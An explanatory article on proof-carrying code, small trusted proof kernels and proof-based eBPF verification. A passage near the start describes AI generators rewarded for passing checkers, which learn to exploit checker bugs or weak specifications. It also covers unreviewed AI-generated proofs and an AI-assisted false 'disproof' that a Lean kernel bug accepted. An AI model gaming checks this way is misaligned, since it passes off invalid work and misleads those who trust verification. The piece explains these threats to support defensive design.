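# Proof-carrying code and small trusted proof kernels for checking machine-generated programs

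## Checking a program instead of trusting its author

Proof-carrying code is a method for running programs from untrusted sources. Whoever supplies the program also supplies a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's rules. Before running the program, the recipient uses a small checker to test whether the proof is valid. If it is, the recipient can run the program without knowing who wrote it or how. Proof assistants, the software in which people and machines write formal proofs, similarly separate finding a proof from checking it. Their search tools can be large and full of mistakes because only one small component, the proof kernel, can accept a theorem.

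Both designs separate the checker from the generator, which produces the program and its proof and can be a person, a compiler, a language model or a search procedure. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the checker but not the generator, so the checker's designers try to keep it small enough for people to read and understand.

### What a formal proof is

A formal proof, unlike an ordinary mathematical proof, leaves no steps for the reader to fill in. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition that David Hilbert arrived at about a century ago. A proof is a sequence of statements A₁, …, Aₙ, where each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ (read "if Aⱼ then Aᵢ"). An axiom is a statement that needs no justification. An inference rule is a fixed pattern for getting a new statement from earlier ones. Hilbert's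 definition uses a single rule, modus ponens, which lets us infer B from A and A ⇒ B.

Suppose a program is about to read cell i of a table whose ten cells have the numbers 0 to 9. Let P stand for "i is between 0 and 9" and Q for "reading cell i is safe", and take two formulas as axioms, P and P ⇒ Q. A proof of Q then has three lines:

1. P (axiom)
2. P ⇒ Q (axiom)
3. Q (modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2)

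A machine checks line 3 by confirming that lines 1 and 2 come earlier and that line 2 consists of line 1, an arrow and line 3. The check compares symbols and doesn't depend on what "table" means.

If someone starts from Q and P ⇒ Q and writes P as the third line, the checker rejects the proof, because modus ponens requires Q ⇒ P for that step. The rejection is correct because Q can be true when P is false. For example, if the memory just past the end of the table is also readable, reading "cell 12" is safe even though 12 is not between 0 and 9.

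A checker that accepted this step would be unsound. A checker is sound if every statement it accepts follows from the axioms, and a soundness bug is a defect that makes it accept a false statement. The worst soundness bugs allow a proof of the statement False, from which everything follows in standard logic, including the claim that any given program is safe. Rejecting a valid proof is inconvenient but not dangerous. A forged proof is something that a checker or a user accepts as a proof although no valid derivation exists.

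Proving something about a program requires a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do or must never do. A specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in order and to contain exactly the items of the input. A host's safety policy is the specification it publishes for code it is willing to run. A tool computes a formula from the program, called the verification condition, whose truth implies that the program meets the policy. The proof that accompanies the code proves this formula.

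The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. It includes the checker, the axioms, the specification, and the compiler, runtime and hardware on which the checker runs, but not the generator that produced the program. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula says the host has to trust only the soundness of its own safety policy and the implementation of a simple checking algorithm. This narrower list assumes that the system running the checker works correctly.

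### Finding a proof and checking one

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. It follows that no program can calculate, from the length of a provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a limit, a machine could try every text up to that length and decide whether a statement has a proof. Some fairly short statements therefore have only enormously long proofs, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Checking a proof, by contrast, always finishes. In Hilbert's system, a checker compares each line with a few earlier lines and stops after the last one.

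The British computer scientist Robin Milner wrote an automatic theorem prover at Swansea in the late 1960s and fed it verification conditions from programs. According to Gordon (2015), in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*, the prover could not handle them, and Milner turned to systems in which a person guides the search and the machine checks the proof. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, reported that a host could check the proofs for their small network programs in 1 to 3 milliseconds. They had automated the search for those particular proofs, but warned that the search for proofs is in general "not completely automatable" and named it as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use.

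AI has since changed how much work it takes to find proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

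Mechanical checking can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, an ordinary machine ran out of memory very quickly, according to his account, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Still, Buzzard could run the check without following 13 million lines of argument.

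The origin of a program doesn't matter, because the checker's result depends only on the program, the proof and the policy. Necula and Lee point out that if someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered code still satisfies the policy. The same reasoning applies to language models. *Automation and Validation* (2025) observes that an AI can produce a wrong proof but the proof assistant will reject it, though it concedes that a proof assistant may have bugs.

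### What the generator may do

How much bugs in the checker matter depends on the generator. A faulty generator, such as a compiler with a defect, makes errors unrelated to those bugs, so it will seldom trigger one. A malicious author looks for them. A generator may also have been optimised to pass the check, for instance a language model that is rewarded during training whenever the checker accepts its output. Training then strengthens any exploit that earns the reward, just as it would strengthen a valid proof, even if nobody intends harm. The slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* warn that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut".

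Views on whether proof assistants should guard against deliberate cheating have changed. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022), Lawrence Paulson, one of the developers of the proof assistant Isabelle, imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and hides it, perhaps by tampering with how formulas appear on screen. Paulson wrote that engineering a proof assistant to prevent this "smacks of paranoia". Lean's official manual now includes a section on such threats, *Validating a Lean Proof*, which distinguishes "honest" submissions, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. The malicious category includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

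The threat model for the rest of the subject is therefore strict. The generator can put anything in the program and the proof, but it does not control the specification, the axioms or the checker.

A Lean file can declare new axioms, and some axioms make any statement provable, so a careful recipient has Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on and checks for any beyond the three standard ones. A Lean file can also run arbitrary code while it compiles. To guard against a hostile submission, the Lean Language Reference recommends writing the theorem statement in a separate trusted file and using a tool named comparator. The tool builds the submission in a sandbox, where code cannot reach the rest of the machine. It then replays the proof through the proof kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file. The recipient still has to trust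 Lean's logic, the proof kernel, comparator, the sandbox and their own statement of the theorem.

### Three questions about any checked proof

A guarantee requires that the derivation is valid, that the checker follows its logic correctly, and that the proved statement means what the user wants. The checker verifies only the first of these. Rute (2025) raised much the same points in *Checking large AI generated projects*, after an AI system named Gauss had produced a long formal proof in number theory. Rute noted that the usual tests do not settle whether the AI exploited a bug in Lean or whether the statement is what it seems to be.

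A proof checker can depart from its logic by design or by accident. Milner (1972), in *Logic for Computable Functions*, describes an early proof checker at Stanford whose logic gives every term a type, which rules out expressions such as a function applied to itself. Milner admits in the manual that the implementation does no type-checking "whatsoever" and relies on users to keep their types consistent. That was workable for honest users, but a hostile generator could have exploited it. A more recent departure was accidental. In July 2026 Lean's proof kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the error to a missing check in the code; the underlying theory was sound.

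The checker cannot establish whether a formal statement means what was intended. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it lets all three numbers be zero. That error would be noticed, since nobody could prove the statement. A specification that is too weak is worse, because a bad program can meet it. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may give no confidence in the original, because the AI may have changed its meaning.

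Some critics think these gaps defeat the whole approach. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and reuse, which formal verification of programs cannot replace. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, renew the criticism after OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, with objections about specification, regress and utility. The specification objection is the question about meaning, and it is serious. Regress, the worry about who checks the checker, is also serious, but less so when the checker is short and many people have studied it. The utility objection is that proofs nobody understands add little to mathematics. Even if that is true, it hardly applies to a host that wants to know whether a piece of code will write outside its own memory,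 because the host needs the conclusion to be true but does not need to understand the proof.

### Testing, signing and sandboxing

Most software relies on other safeguards, such as testing, which runs the program on sample inputs. Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A proof covers every input, but only for the property in the specification. Testing can find faults that nobody thought to specify.

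Code signing uses a cryptographic signature to show who released a program and that nobody has altered it since. Necula calls this weak because it depends on personal authority, and trusted people, like the compilers they write, make mistakes and are sometimes malicious. For code from a language model, a signature would show which company's model wrote it but not what the code does.

Sandboxing confines code that may be harmful. One version, software fault isolation, inserts checks into the program, which slow it down each time they run. Necula and Lee's programs needed no such checks after the host had validated the proof, and their network programs ran faster than versions made safe by other means. However, somebody had to find the proof. A producer who cannot prove that an operation is safe can combine the two methods by inserting a run-time check there and proving the easier statement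 that remains.

### Origins

The first proof checker is generally held to be Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began developing in 1967. Milner's Stanford LCF followed in 1972. It was named after the Logic for Computable Functions, which Dana Scott had devised in 1969, and it kept whole proofs in memory, which large proofs could exhaust. Around 1973 Milner moved to Edinburgh and started on a successor, Edinburgh LCF, which its designers presented in a 1979 book. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, its central idea is to discard the steps of a proof and keep only the theorem, as a value of an abstract data type that only the inference rules can produce. Many of today's proof assistants descend from Edinburgh LCF. In 1996, Necula and Lee at Carnegie Mellon University introduced proof-carrying code, which applied proof checking to the practical problem of safely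 running untrusted machine code inside the operating-system kernel, where a single bad memory write can crash the whole computer.

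## How a host checks code that arrives with a proof

In the protocol that Necula and Lee designed in 1996, the host is an operating-system kernel and the producer is an application that wants to run its own machine code inside it. The exchange has five steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. It consists of a verification-condition generator, which turns machine code into a formula, a list of axioms and inference rules, and a precondition, which states what the host guarantees whenever it calls the code.
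2. The producer runs the generator on its program and proves the resulting verification condition, using only the published rules.
3. The producer sends the machine code and the proof.
4. The host runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received, and checks that the proof is a valid proof of the formula that comes out.
5. If so, the host loads the code and runs it as often as it likes, with no safety checks while it runs.

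In step 4 the host computes the verification condition itself. If it accepted one from the producer, a malicious producer could send a dangerous program with a correct proof about a harmless one.

### From machine code to a formula

Necula and Lee define safety using an imaginary processor called the abstract machine. It executes the instructions of the DEC Alpha, a 64-bit processor from the 1990s, but adds a check before each memory access. The check rd(a) succeeds if the program may read the 8-byte word at address a, and wr(a) succeeds if the program may also write there. If a check fails, the abstract machine has no next state and stops. A program is safe if this never happens. Once a proof shows that every check would succeed, a real Alpha can run the program without the checks and still behave exactly like the abstract machine.

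The abstract machine leaves out pipelines, caches and timing. This keeps it simple enough to trust, but the guarantee does not cover anything that depends on them.

The generator works backwards from the end of the program. For each instruction i it computes a formula VCᵢ, which describes what must be true just before instruction i for the rest of the program to run safely. In the rules below, m is the memory, sel(m, a) is the word at address a, and upd(m, a, v) is the memory after a write of v to address a. The sign ⊕ is addition modulo 2⁶⁴, which is how the hardware adds. Post is the postcondition, a requirement the host may place on the final state.

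| Instruction i | Effect | VCᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| LDQ d, n(s) | loads the word at address s ⊕ n into register d | rd(s ⊕ n) ∧ VCᵢ₊₁, with sel(m, s ⊕ n) in place of d |
| STQ s, n(d) | stores register s at address d ⊕ n | wr(d ⊕ n) ∧ VCᵢ₊₁, with upd(m, d ⊕ n, s) in place of m |
| BEQ s, n | skips the next n instructions if s is 0 | (s = 0 ⇒ VCᵢ₊ₙ₊₁) ∧ (s ≠ 0 ⇒ VCᵢ₊₁) |
| RET | returns to the host | Post |

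The rule for a load has two parts. First, the address must be readable, which the abstract machine checks. Second, any condition that later instructions require of register d must already hold for the word at that address, because the load copies that word into d. The replacement in the right-hand column expresses this second part.

### A worked example

Necula and Lee illustrate the method with a kernel that keeps a table with one entry for each user process. An entry consists of two words, a tag and a data word. The kernel lets a process install code that works on its own entry, and it calls this code with the address of the entry in register r0. The code may read both words. It may write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may not touch anything else. The precondition is

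Pre = (r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0) ∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ (sel(m, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)).

Its first part states that r0 holds a proper 64-bit value. The postcondition is just "true", so the host requires nothing of the final state. Now take a program that stores the contents of r2 in the data word if the tag allows it:

```
0  LDQ r1, 0(r0)    load the tag into r1
1  BEQ r1, 1        if the tag is 0, skip the store
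2  STQ r2, 8(r0)    store r2 in the data word
3  RET
```

The generator starts at the last line:

- VC₃ = true, which is the postcondition.
- VC₂ = wr(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ true, or simply wr(r0 ⊕ 8).
- VC₁ = (r1 = 0 ⇒ true) ∧ (r1 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)). The first half is always true, which leaves r1 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8).
- VC₀ = rd(r0 ⊕ 0) ∧ (sel(m, r0 ⊕ 0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)).

The verification condition for the whole program is that Pre ⇒ VC₀ for all values of the registers and all states of the memory.

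The proof starts by assuming Pre. Its first part gives r0 ⊕ 0 = r0, so VC₀ becomes rd(r0) ∧ (sel(m, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8)). Both halves are parts of Pre, so the rule that joins two proved formulas with "and" completes the proof. The proof doesn't use rd(r0 ⊕ 8), because the program never reads the data word.

If we delete the branch, the store follows the load directly, and the same rules give

VC₀ = rd(r0 ⊕ 0) ∧ wr(r0 ⊕ 8).

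The program now needs permission to write to the data word regardless of the tag, but Pre grants it only when the tag is nonzero. Suppose the tag is zero and the data word is read-only. Then Pre is true and VC₀ is false, so the verification condition is false, and no theorem prover can prove it if the host's rules are sound.

Necula and Lee's own example program is deliberately more awkward. It loads and increments the data word before checking the tag, overwrites r0, and addresses memory through a different register. Its simplified verification condition is still much like the one above, because the backward rules track values rather than register names. A producer can therefore optimise code heavily without making it much harder to prove safe.

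A proof of the verification condition guarantees safety because of a theorem about the generator. Necula proved this theorem for a similar machine in 1997. If VCᵢ is true when the abstract machine reaches instruction i, then either the program returns with its postcondition true, or the machine can take another step, after which the next instruction's formula is true. For a load, the first half of VCᵢ is the check that could have stopped the machine, and the second half is the next instruction's formula in the new state. The precondition makes VC₀ true at the start, so by induction the machine never gets stuck.

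### Why tampering is caught or harmless

If an attacker deletes the branch from the example but leaves the old proof attached, the host computes the new verification condition, finds that the proof is for a different formula, and rejects the program. If the attacker changes the proof instead, it will normally either be invalid or prove a formula other than the host's.

Some changes still pass the check. If the attacker replaces r2 with r3 in the store instruction, the verification condition stays the same, since it concerns only the address and not the value. The old proof is still valid, so the host runs the altered program, which writes the wrong number into the data word. The policy allows any number there, so the host is no worse off, although the user who wanted the right number is. A digital signature would reveal the change, and Necula's textbook chapter on proof-carrying code treats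 signatures as a complement to proofs.

### Turning proof checking into type checking

The host needs proofs in a form that a small program can check. Necula and Lee chose the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small typed language that Robert Harper, Furio Honsell and Gordon Plotkin had designed for describing logics. In an ordinary programming language, a type checker makes sure that a function that expects a number does not receive a piece of text. LF has a type "pf P" for every formula P, and the values of that type are the proofs of P. An inference rule is then a constant that takes proofs of the premises and gives a proof of the conclusion. The rules for introducing "and" and "implies" look like this, where Π means "for every":

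```
andi : Πp. Πr.  pf p → pf r → pf (p ∧ r)
impi : Πp. Πr.  (pf p → pf r) → pf (p ⇒ r)
```

Necula's chapter gives a proof of F ⇒ (F ∧ F) as an example:

```
impi F (F ∧ F) (λx : pf F.  andi F F x x)
```

The part that begins with λ is a function that takes any proof x of F and returns a proof of F ∧ F. Since x has type pf F, the type checker gives "andi F F x x" the type pf (F ∧ F). The function therefore has type pf F → pf (F ∧ F), which is what impi needs to produce a proof of F ⇒ (F ∧ F). If a forger tries to prove F ∧ G by writing "andi F G x x", the type checker rejects it because x is a proof of F, not G. The forger also can't use the assumption x outside the function, because x is a local variable and is undefined there.

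Necula proved in 1997 that, for the logic he used, well-typed expressions of type pf P correspond exactly to the derivations of P. The type checker contains nothing specific to memory or packets. The host describes each logic in a list of constants, called a signature, and can switch policies by changing only the signature. Necula and Lee's checker took about five pages of C, and it validated the proof for their awkward example in 1.4 milliseconds.

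The host also has to trust every rule in the signature. Necula admits that the arithmetic rules in these experiments were chosen "a bit haphazardly", as the need arose. A single false rule about 64-bit arithmetic could let a bad program through, even if the type checker works correctly.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested whether the method was practical by applying it to packet filters. A packet filter is a small routine that checks whether each packet arriving from the network should go to an application. It runs very often, so speed matters, and it runs fastest inside the kernel, where a mistake is dangerous. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area and branch only forwards. The last rule excludes loops, so every filter terminates.

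They wrote four filters by hand in Alpha assembly language. IP, ARP and TCP, in the table below, are standard network protocols.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together (bytes) | Validation (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

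The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee call their theorem prover "a toy". It found each proof in 5 to 10 seconds, but at first they had to add facts to it, for example that a number greater than zero is also at least zero.

They then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon and compared them with three alternatives. The BSD Packet Filter (BPF), the ancestor of today's eBPF, interprets filters written in a restricted language and checks each memory access at run time. It was about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. Filters written in the safe subset of Modula-3 took about twice as long as the proof-carrying ones, partly because the compiler had no access to the fact that every packet is at least 64 bytes long and so kept unnecessary bounds checks. In proof-carrying code, that fact is part of the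 precondition, so the proof can use it.

The proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, the third alternative. This comparison is the most informative because both versions started from the same hand-written assembly code and differed mainly in the inserted checks. The proof-carrying filters were faster even though Necula and Lee had relaxed the rules for the fault-isolated filters, letting them access a whole 2,048-byte block around the packet. Much of the tenfold gap with BPF, by contrast, comes from BPF interpreting its filters instead of running them as machine code.

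Validating the proof takes time at start-up, which a filter makes up by processing packets faster. The TCP filter's total time, including validation, fell below that of BPF after 1,200 packets, Modula-3 after 10,500 and software fault isolation after 28,000. The network carried roughly 1,000 packets per second, so even the longest of these took less than half a minute.

### Loops

The backward rules alone cannot handle a loop, because the formula for an instruction inside the loop would depend on itself. For each loop, the producer therefore supplies an invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the start of the loop. The generator cuts the program into loop-free pieces at the start of each loop. It requires proofs that the invariant is true when execution first reaches the loop, that one pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition if the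 loop leads to a return. Memory accesses inside the loop must be safe given only the invariant.

Loop invariants come from the same untrusted source as the code, but the host can still use them safely. Suppose a cheating producer gives False as the invariant. Everything inside the loop is then easy to prove, because any statement follows from False. But the producer also has to prove that the invariant is true when execution first reaches the loop, which means proving False from the host's precondition. That is impossible if the rules are sound and the precondition can be satisfied.

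Necula and Lee tested their handling of loops on a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of an IP header. The routine ran twice as fast as the standard C version in the kernel they used, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to validate. They had to write the loop invariant by hand because their prover could not find it.

Necula's 1997 paper also applies the method to a different kind of host, the run-time system of the programming language ML. ML's type system keeps programs from misusing memory, but programmers often extend the run-time system in C or assembly language, which lack that protection. Necula wrote an assembly function that adds up a list whose elements are integers or pairs of integers. The policy was a set of typing rules for data layout, for example that a non-empty list is the address of two readable words, the first holding an element and the second the rest of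 the list. The loop invariant was that one register holds a valid list and another an integer. Necula used the same proof checker as for the packet filters, with a new signature. Validating the proof took much less time than a trusted optimising compiler would have needed to produce equally safe code from ML source.

This invariant gives only the types of the registers in use, which a compiler already has. In 1997 Necula doubted that proving programs safe from scratch would scale to realistic sizes. He instead proposed a certifying compiler, which translates a program from a safe language into machine code and produces the invariants and the proof as it goes.

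*A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000) describes a proof-carrying code system that compiled Java programs into machine code for Intel processors. Its compiler and proof generator were still under heavy development, but the host did not have to trust them.

### Making proofs smaller

Proofs for real programs turned out to be very large. The LF proof of F ⇒ (F ∧ F) above contains six copies of F, although the statement has only three. For a conjunction of n copies of F, the proof contains between about n log n and n²/2 copies, depending on how the conjunction is bracketed. In a real verification condition, F can itself be long.

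The condition can grow quickly. The rule for a branch includes the formulas for both outcomes, so the formula for the code after an if-statement appears twice. Twenty if-statements in a row could produce about a million copies of the formula for the last instruction. Adding invariants between the if-statements, even where there is no loop, keeps each piece of the condition small. According to Necula's chapter, the condition for a program of millions of instructions often needed hundreds of megabytes, so a more efficient generator sends the checker one piece at a time and discards it after the check.

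Necula and Lee (1998), in *Efficient Representation and Validation of Proofs*, removed most of the repetition from the proofs themselves. In their format, implicit LF, the producer leaves out whatever the checker can work out for itself. The example shrinks to

```
impi ? ? (λx : ?.  andi ? ? x x)
```

The host has already computed the formula that this must prove, F ⇒ (F ∧ F). It matches the formula against the conclusion of impi, p ⇒ r, and finds that the first two gaps are F and F ∧ F. So x must be a proof of F, which fills the third gap, and andi must produce F ∧ F, which fills the last two. The checker fills the gaps from the host's own formula in one pass, with no search. Leaving these gaps in the proofs reduced them from several megabytes to tens of kilobytes.

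In oracle-based checking, the producer sends a string of bits, called an oracle, instead of a written proof. The host runs a simple theorem prover, and wherever several rules could apply, the bits specify which one to use. Choosing among four rules takes two bits, and no bits are needed where only one rule fits. The host doesn't have to trust the oracle, because the prover applies only the host's rules. If the bits are wrong, the prover fails to find a proof.

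Necula (2001), in *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*, reported that the technique worked on Java programs of up to 100,000 lines, with oracles 15% of the size of the machine code. Necula and Rahul (2001) give an average of 12%, one-thirtieth the size of earlier proofs. Earlier proofs would then have been about 3.6 times the size of the code, which is close to the factor of four that Wu, Appel and Stump (2003), in *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, give for implicit LF. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the 10–40% of code size that Colby and colleagues give for proofs before oracles, though they may have measured a different encoding.

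Wu and colleagues, who wanted to remove the typing rules from the trusted part, also point out that the oracle percentages don't count a third item the Java system sent with the code and the oracle, a class file describing the types of all the program's procedures. Even so, size was no longer the main obstacle for Java type safety.

### What limited adoption, and what spread instead

Necula and Lee's 1996 paper won a best-paper award, but full proof-carrying code never became a common way to distribute software. The main difficulty was producing the proofs. A certifying compiler can generate them automatically when the policy closely follows the source language's type system. But a host that needs only type safety has simpler options, such as accepting programs in a safe language and compiling them itself.

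Proofs are more useful for policies that go beyond types. Necula's chapter describes a host that lets a program read local files and send data over the network, but forbids the program from sending once it has read a file. The generator records the calls the program has made, and for each "send" it adds the condition that no "read" has come before. A proof can establish this in advance, so the host doesn't need to monitor the program while it runs. For policies like this, though, a person often has to supply invariants or help with the proof, and the work grows with the complexity of the policy. Each new set of rules also needs a new soundness proof, and all hosts would have to agree on one logic for programs to move freely between them.

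A simpler version of the idea did spread, in Java. Java compilers normally produce bytecode, which consists of instructions for a virtual machine rather than a real processor and comes with type declarations. Before the host runs the bytecode, its verifier checks that the instructions are consistent with those declarations. Necula counts this as a form of proof-carrying code because the untrusted program contains information meant to make it easier to check. The verifier in Sun's KVM virtual machine also requires the program to include its loop invariants, which makes checking simpler and faster.

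The bytecode verifier needs no separate proof because the designers of bytecode made it easy to check. For example, a single instruction computes an array element's address, checks the bounds and reads the element. In machine code these are separate steps, which an optimising compiler may move apart and mix with other instructions, so a checker has to determine which steps belong together.

This approach is simple, but the host has to interpret the bytecode or compile and optimise it. A producer who can prove that an array index is always in range still cannot leave out the bounds check. Java's bytecode types also cannot express the policy in the worked example, which lets a program write the data word only when the tag is not zero.

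## Proof checking in the Linux kernel

eBPF lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel. It is the modern successor to the BSD Packet Filter, which Necula and Lee used as a comparison, and companies use it for networking, security and monitoring. The programs run in the kernel's own memory, so an unsafe one can give an attacker control of the machine. When a user loads a program, the eBPF verifier therefore analyses its bytecode and accepts it only if it can establish that every memory access stays in bounds and that the program always terminates. Linux then compiles the bytecode to machine code.

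The verifier receives no proof, so it has to work out from the bytecode alone why a program is safe, and this has made it large. In *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible in-kernel verifiers*, Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) put the verifier's main file at about 10,000 lines of C and counted ten published vulnerabilities in it that year.

An older bug, from 2018, involved 32-bit right shifts. Such a shift should discard the upper half of a 64-bit register before shifting, but the verifier discarded it afterwards. If the register contains 2³² and the program shifts it right by 31 places, the real result is 0, but the verifier computed 2. A program could then subtract 2 and use the result as an array index. The verifier would compute an index of 0 and approve the access, but the program would write to element −2, outside the array.

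### Why the verifier rejects safe programs

The verifier stores a description of each register's possible values. *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues) describes this as four ranges, which cover the signed and unsigned readings of the 64-bit and 32-bit contents, and a record of which individual bits are known. The verifier updates the description after each instruction and follows each branch separately. Ranges are quick to compute, but each one describes a single register, so the verifier loses most relationships between registers.

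Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, show the effect with a program that stores two stack traces, which are lists of the function calls in progress, one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. In simplified form:

```
u = get_stack(buffer, 800)            store the first trace
if u < 0, return                      a negative result is an error
k = get_stack(buffer + u, 800 - u)    store the second in the space left
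```

The function get_stack writes at most the number of bytes in its last argument and returns the number it wrote. After the second line, the verifier's range for u is [0, 800]. Its range for 800 − u is also [0, 800]. The second trace can extend as far as byte u + (800 − u), and adding the two ranges gives

[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600].

The true sum is always 800. To reach 1600, u would have to be 800 in the first term and 0 in the second. The verifier has no record that both terms come from the same u, so it rejects the program.

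Developers get around such rejections by rewriting their C code or turning off compiler optimisations, but these workarounds can fail with the next compiler version. The verifier could track relationships between registers instead, but that would make it slower and add more trusted code to the kernel.

### The eBPF Certificate Framework

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su presented another solution, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), at the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2025. BCF keeps the existing verifier and asks for a proof only where its analysis fails:

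1. The verifier reaches a safety check C that it cannot establish. It traces back from the failing instruction to find the earlier instructions that affect it.
2. It goes through those instructions again in order. This time it records each computation exactly, as a formula, instead of reducing it to a range. It also records P, the branch conditions that lead execution down this path.
3. It builds the formula φ = P ∧ ¬C, which means "execution takes this path and the check fails". It then pauses and sends φ to user space, where ordinary programs run.
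4. In user space, an SMT solver looks for values that make φ true. An SMT solver is a search program for formulas about things like machine arithmetic. If no such values exist, the solver produces a refutation, a step-by-step derivation of False from φ.
5. A checker in the kernel checks every step of the refutation and confirms that it starts from φ. If it does, the verifier tightens its ranges or drops the path, and continues.

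As in Necula and Lee's protocol, the host computes the formula itself.

In the stack-trace program, let s be the result of the first call. P gives 0 ≤ s ≤ 800, and the failed check becomes s + (800 − s) > 800. The refutation has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps only remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The others rewrite 800 − s as 800 + (−s), cancel s, and arrive at 800 > 800, which is false.

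BCF can also show that a path is impossible. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, the message that proposed BCF to the Linux developers, describes a program that shifts a signed 32-bit number right by 31 places. Only copies of the sign bit remain, so the result is 0 or −1. A bitwise AND with −134 then gives 0 or −134. The verifier nevertheless followed a path on which the value was −136, found an uninitialised register there and rejected the program. The solver, cvc5, proved the path impossible in 715 steps.

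Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, and BCF's checker has about 5,000. Sun reports that, with BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about three seconds to check.

Sun reduced 1,588 compiled files to 512 programs by removing duplicates that led the verifier through the same analysis. Sun found the rejections by compiling the same source code with different compiler settings. The 79% success rate is therefore good evidence that BCF can repair rejections caused by a compiler's choices, but weaker evidence about rejected eBPF programs in general.

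One program that Sun analysed by hand comes from the monitoring tool Inspektor Gadget. It copies the lower half of a register and checks that the copy is at most 499. Later it uses the lowest nine bits of the original register as an index into a 501-byte table. The index can never exceed 499, but the verifier applied that limit only to the copy, so it allowed for an index as high as 511.

Sun sent the first 17 patches to the Linux developers in November 2025 as a request for comments, with three more sets to follow. The patch for the checker, *[PATCH RFC 02/17] bpf*, adds only a skeleton, and its type check for formulas is still empty. Eight days later Alexei Starovoitov (2025), one of eBPF's maintainers, asked about the test programs and wrote "This is not a review yet." Cai and colleagues, whose tests were published a year after Sun's proposal, had to add BCF to Linux as a set of patches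 to run them.

### Other ways to use proofs in eBPF

In BCF, the machine that loads a program also has to run the solver. Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and Nagarakatte published in 2026, moves this work to compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the kernel's verifier, obtains a refutation for each check that would fail, and stores the refutations in the program file. The program then loads without a solver or a pause. However, the copy has to produce the same formulas as the loading machine's verifier, so a change to that verifier could make the stored refutations useless.

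ExoBPF, Nelson and colleagues' 2021 prototype, is much closer to the original proof-carrying code. To check programs, the kernel would need only a specification of eBPF safety and a checker for Lean proofs, and each application would choose how to produce its proof. Nelson and colleagues wrote their own version of the verifier in Lean and proved once that it accepts only safe programs. Each program's proof combines this general proof with a short proof that the Lean verifier accepts the program.

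The general proof was 28 megabytes and took 7.5 seconds to check. The short proof for their example program was 8 kilobytes and took 1.3 seconds. A host could store the result of the general check, but checking the short proof would still take hundreds of times longer than Necula and Lee's checker needed for a packet filter in 1996. The second method, which used a solver, could handle more programs, but its proofs were larger and took longer to check. According to Cai and colleagues, the size of the proofs was a serious problem and the project ended.

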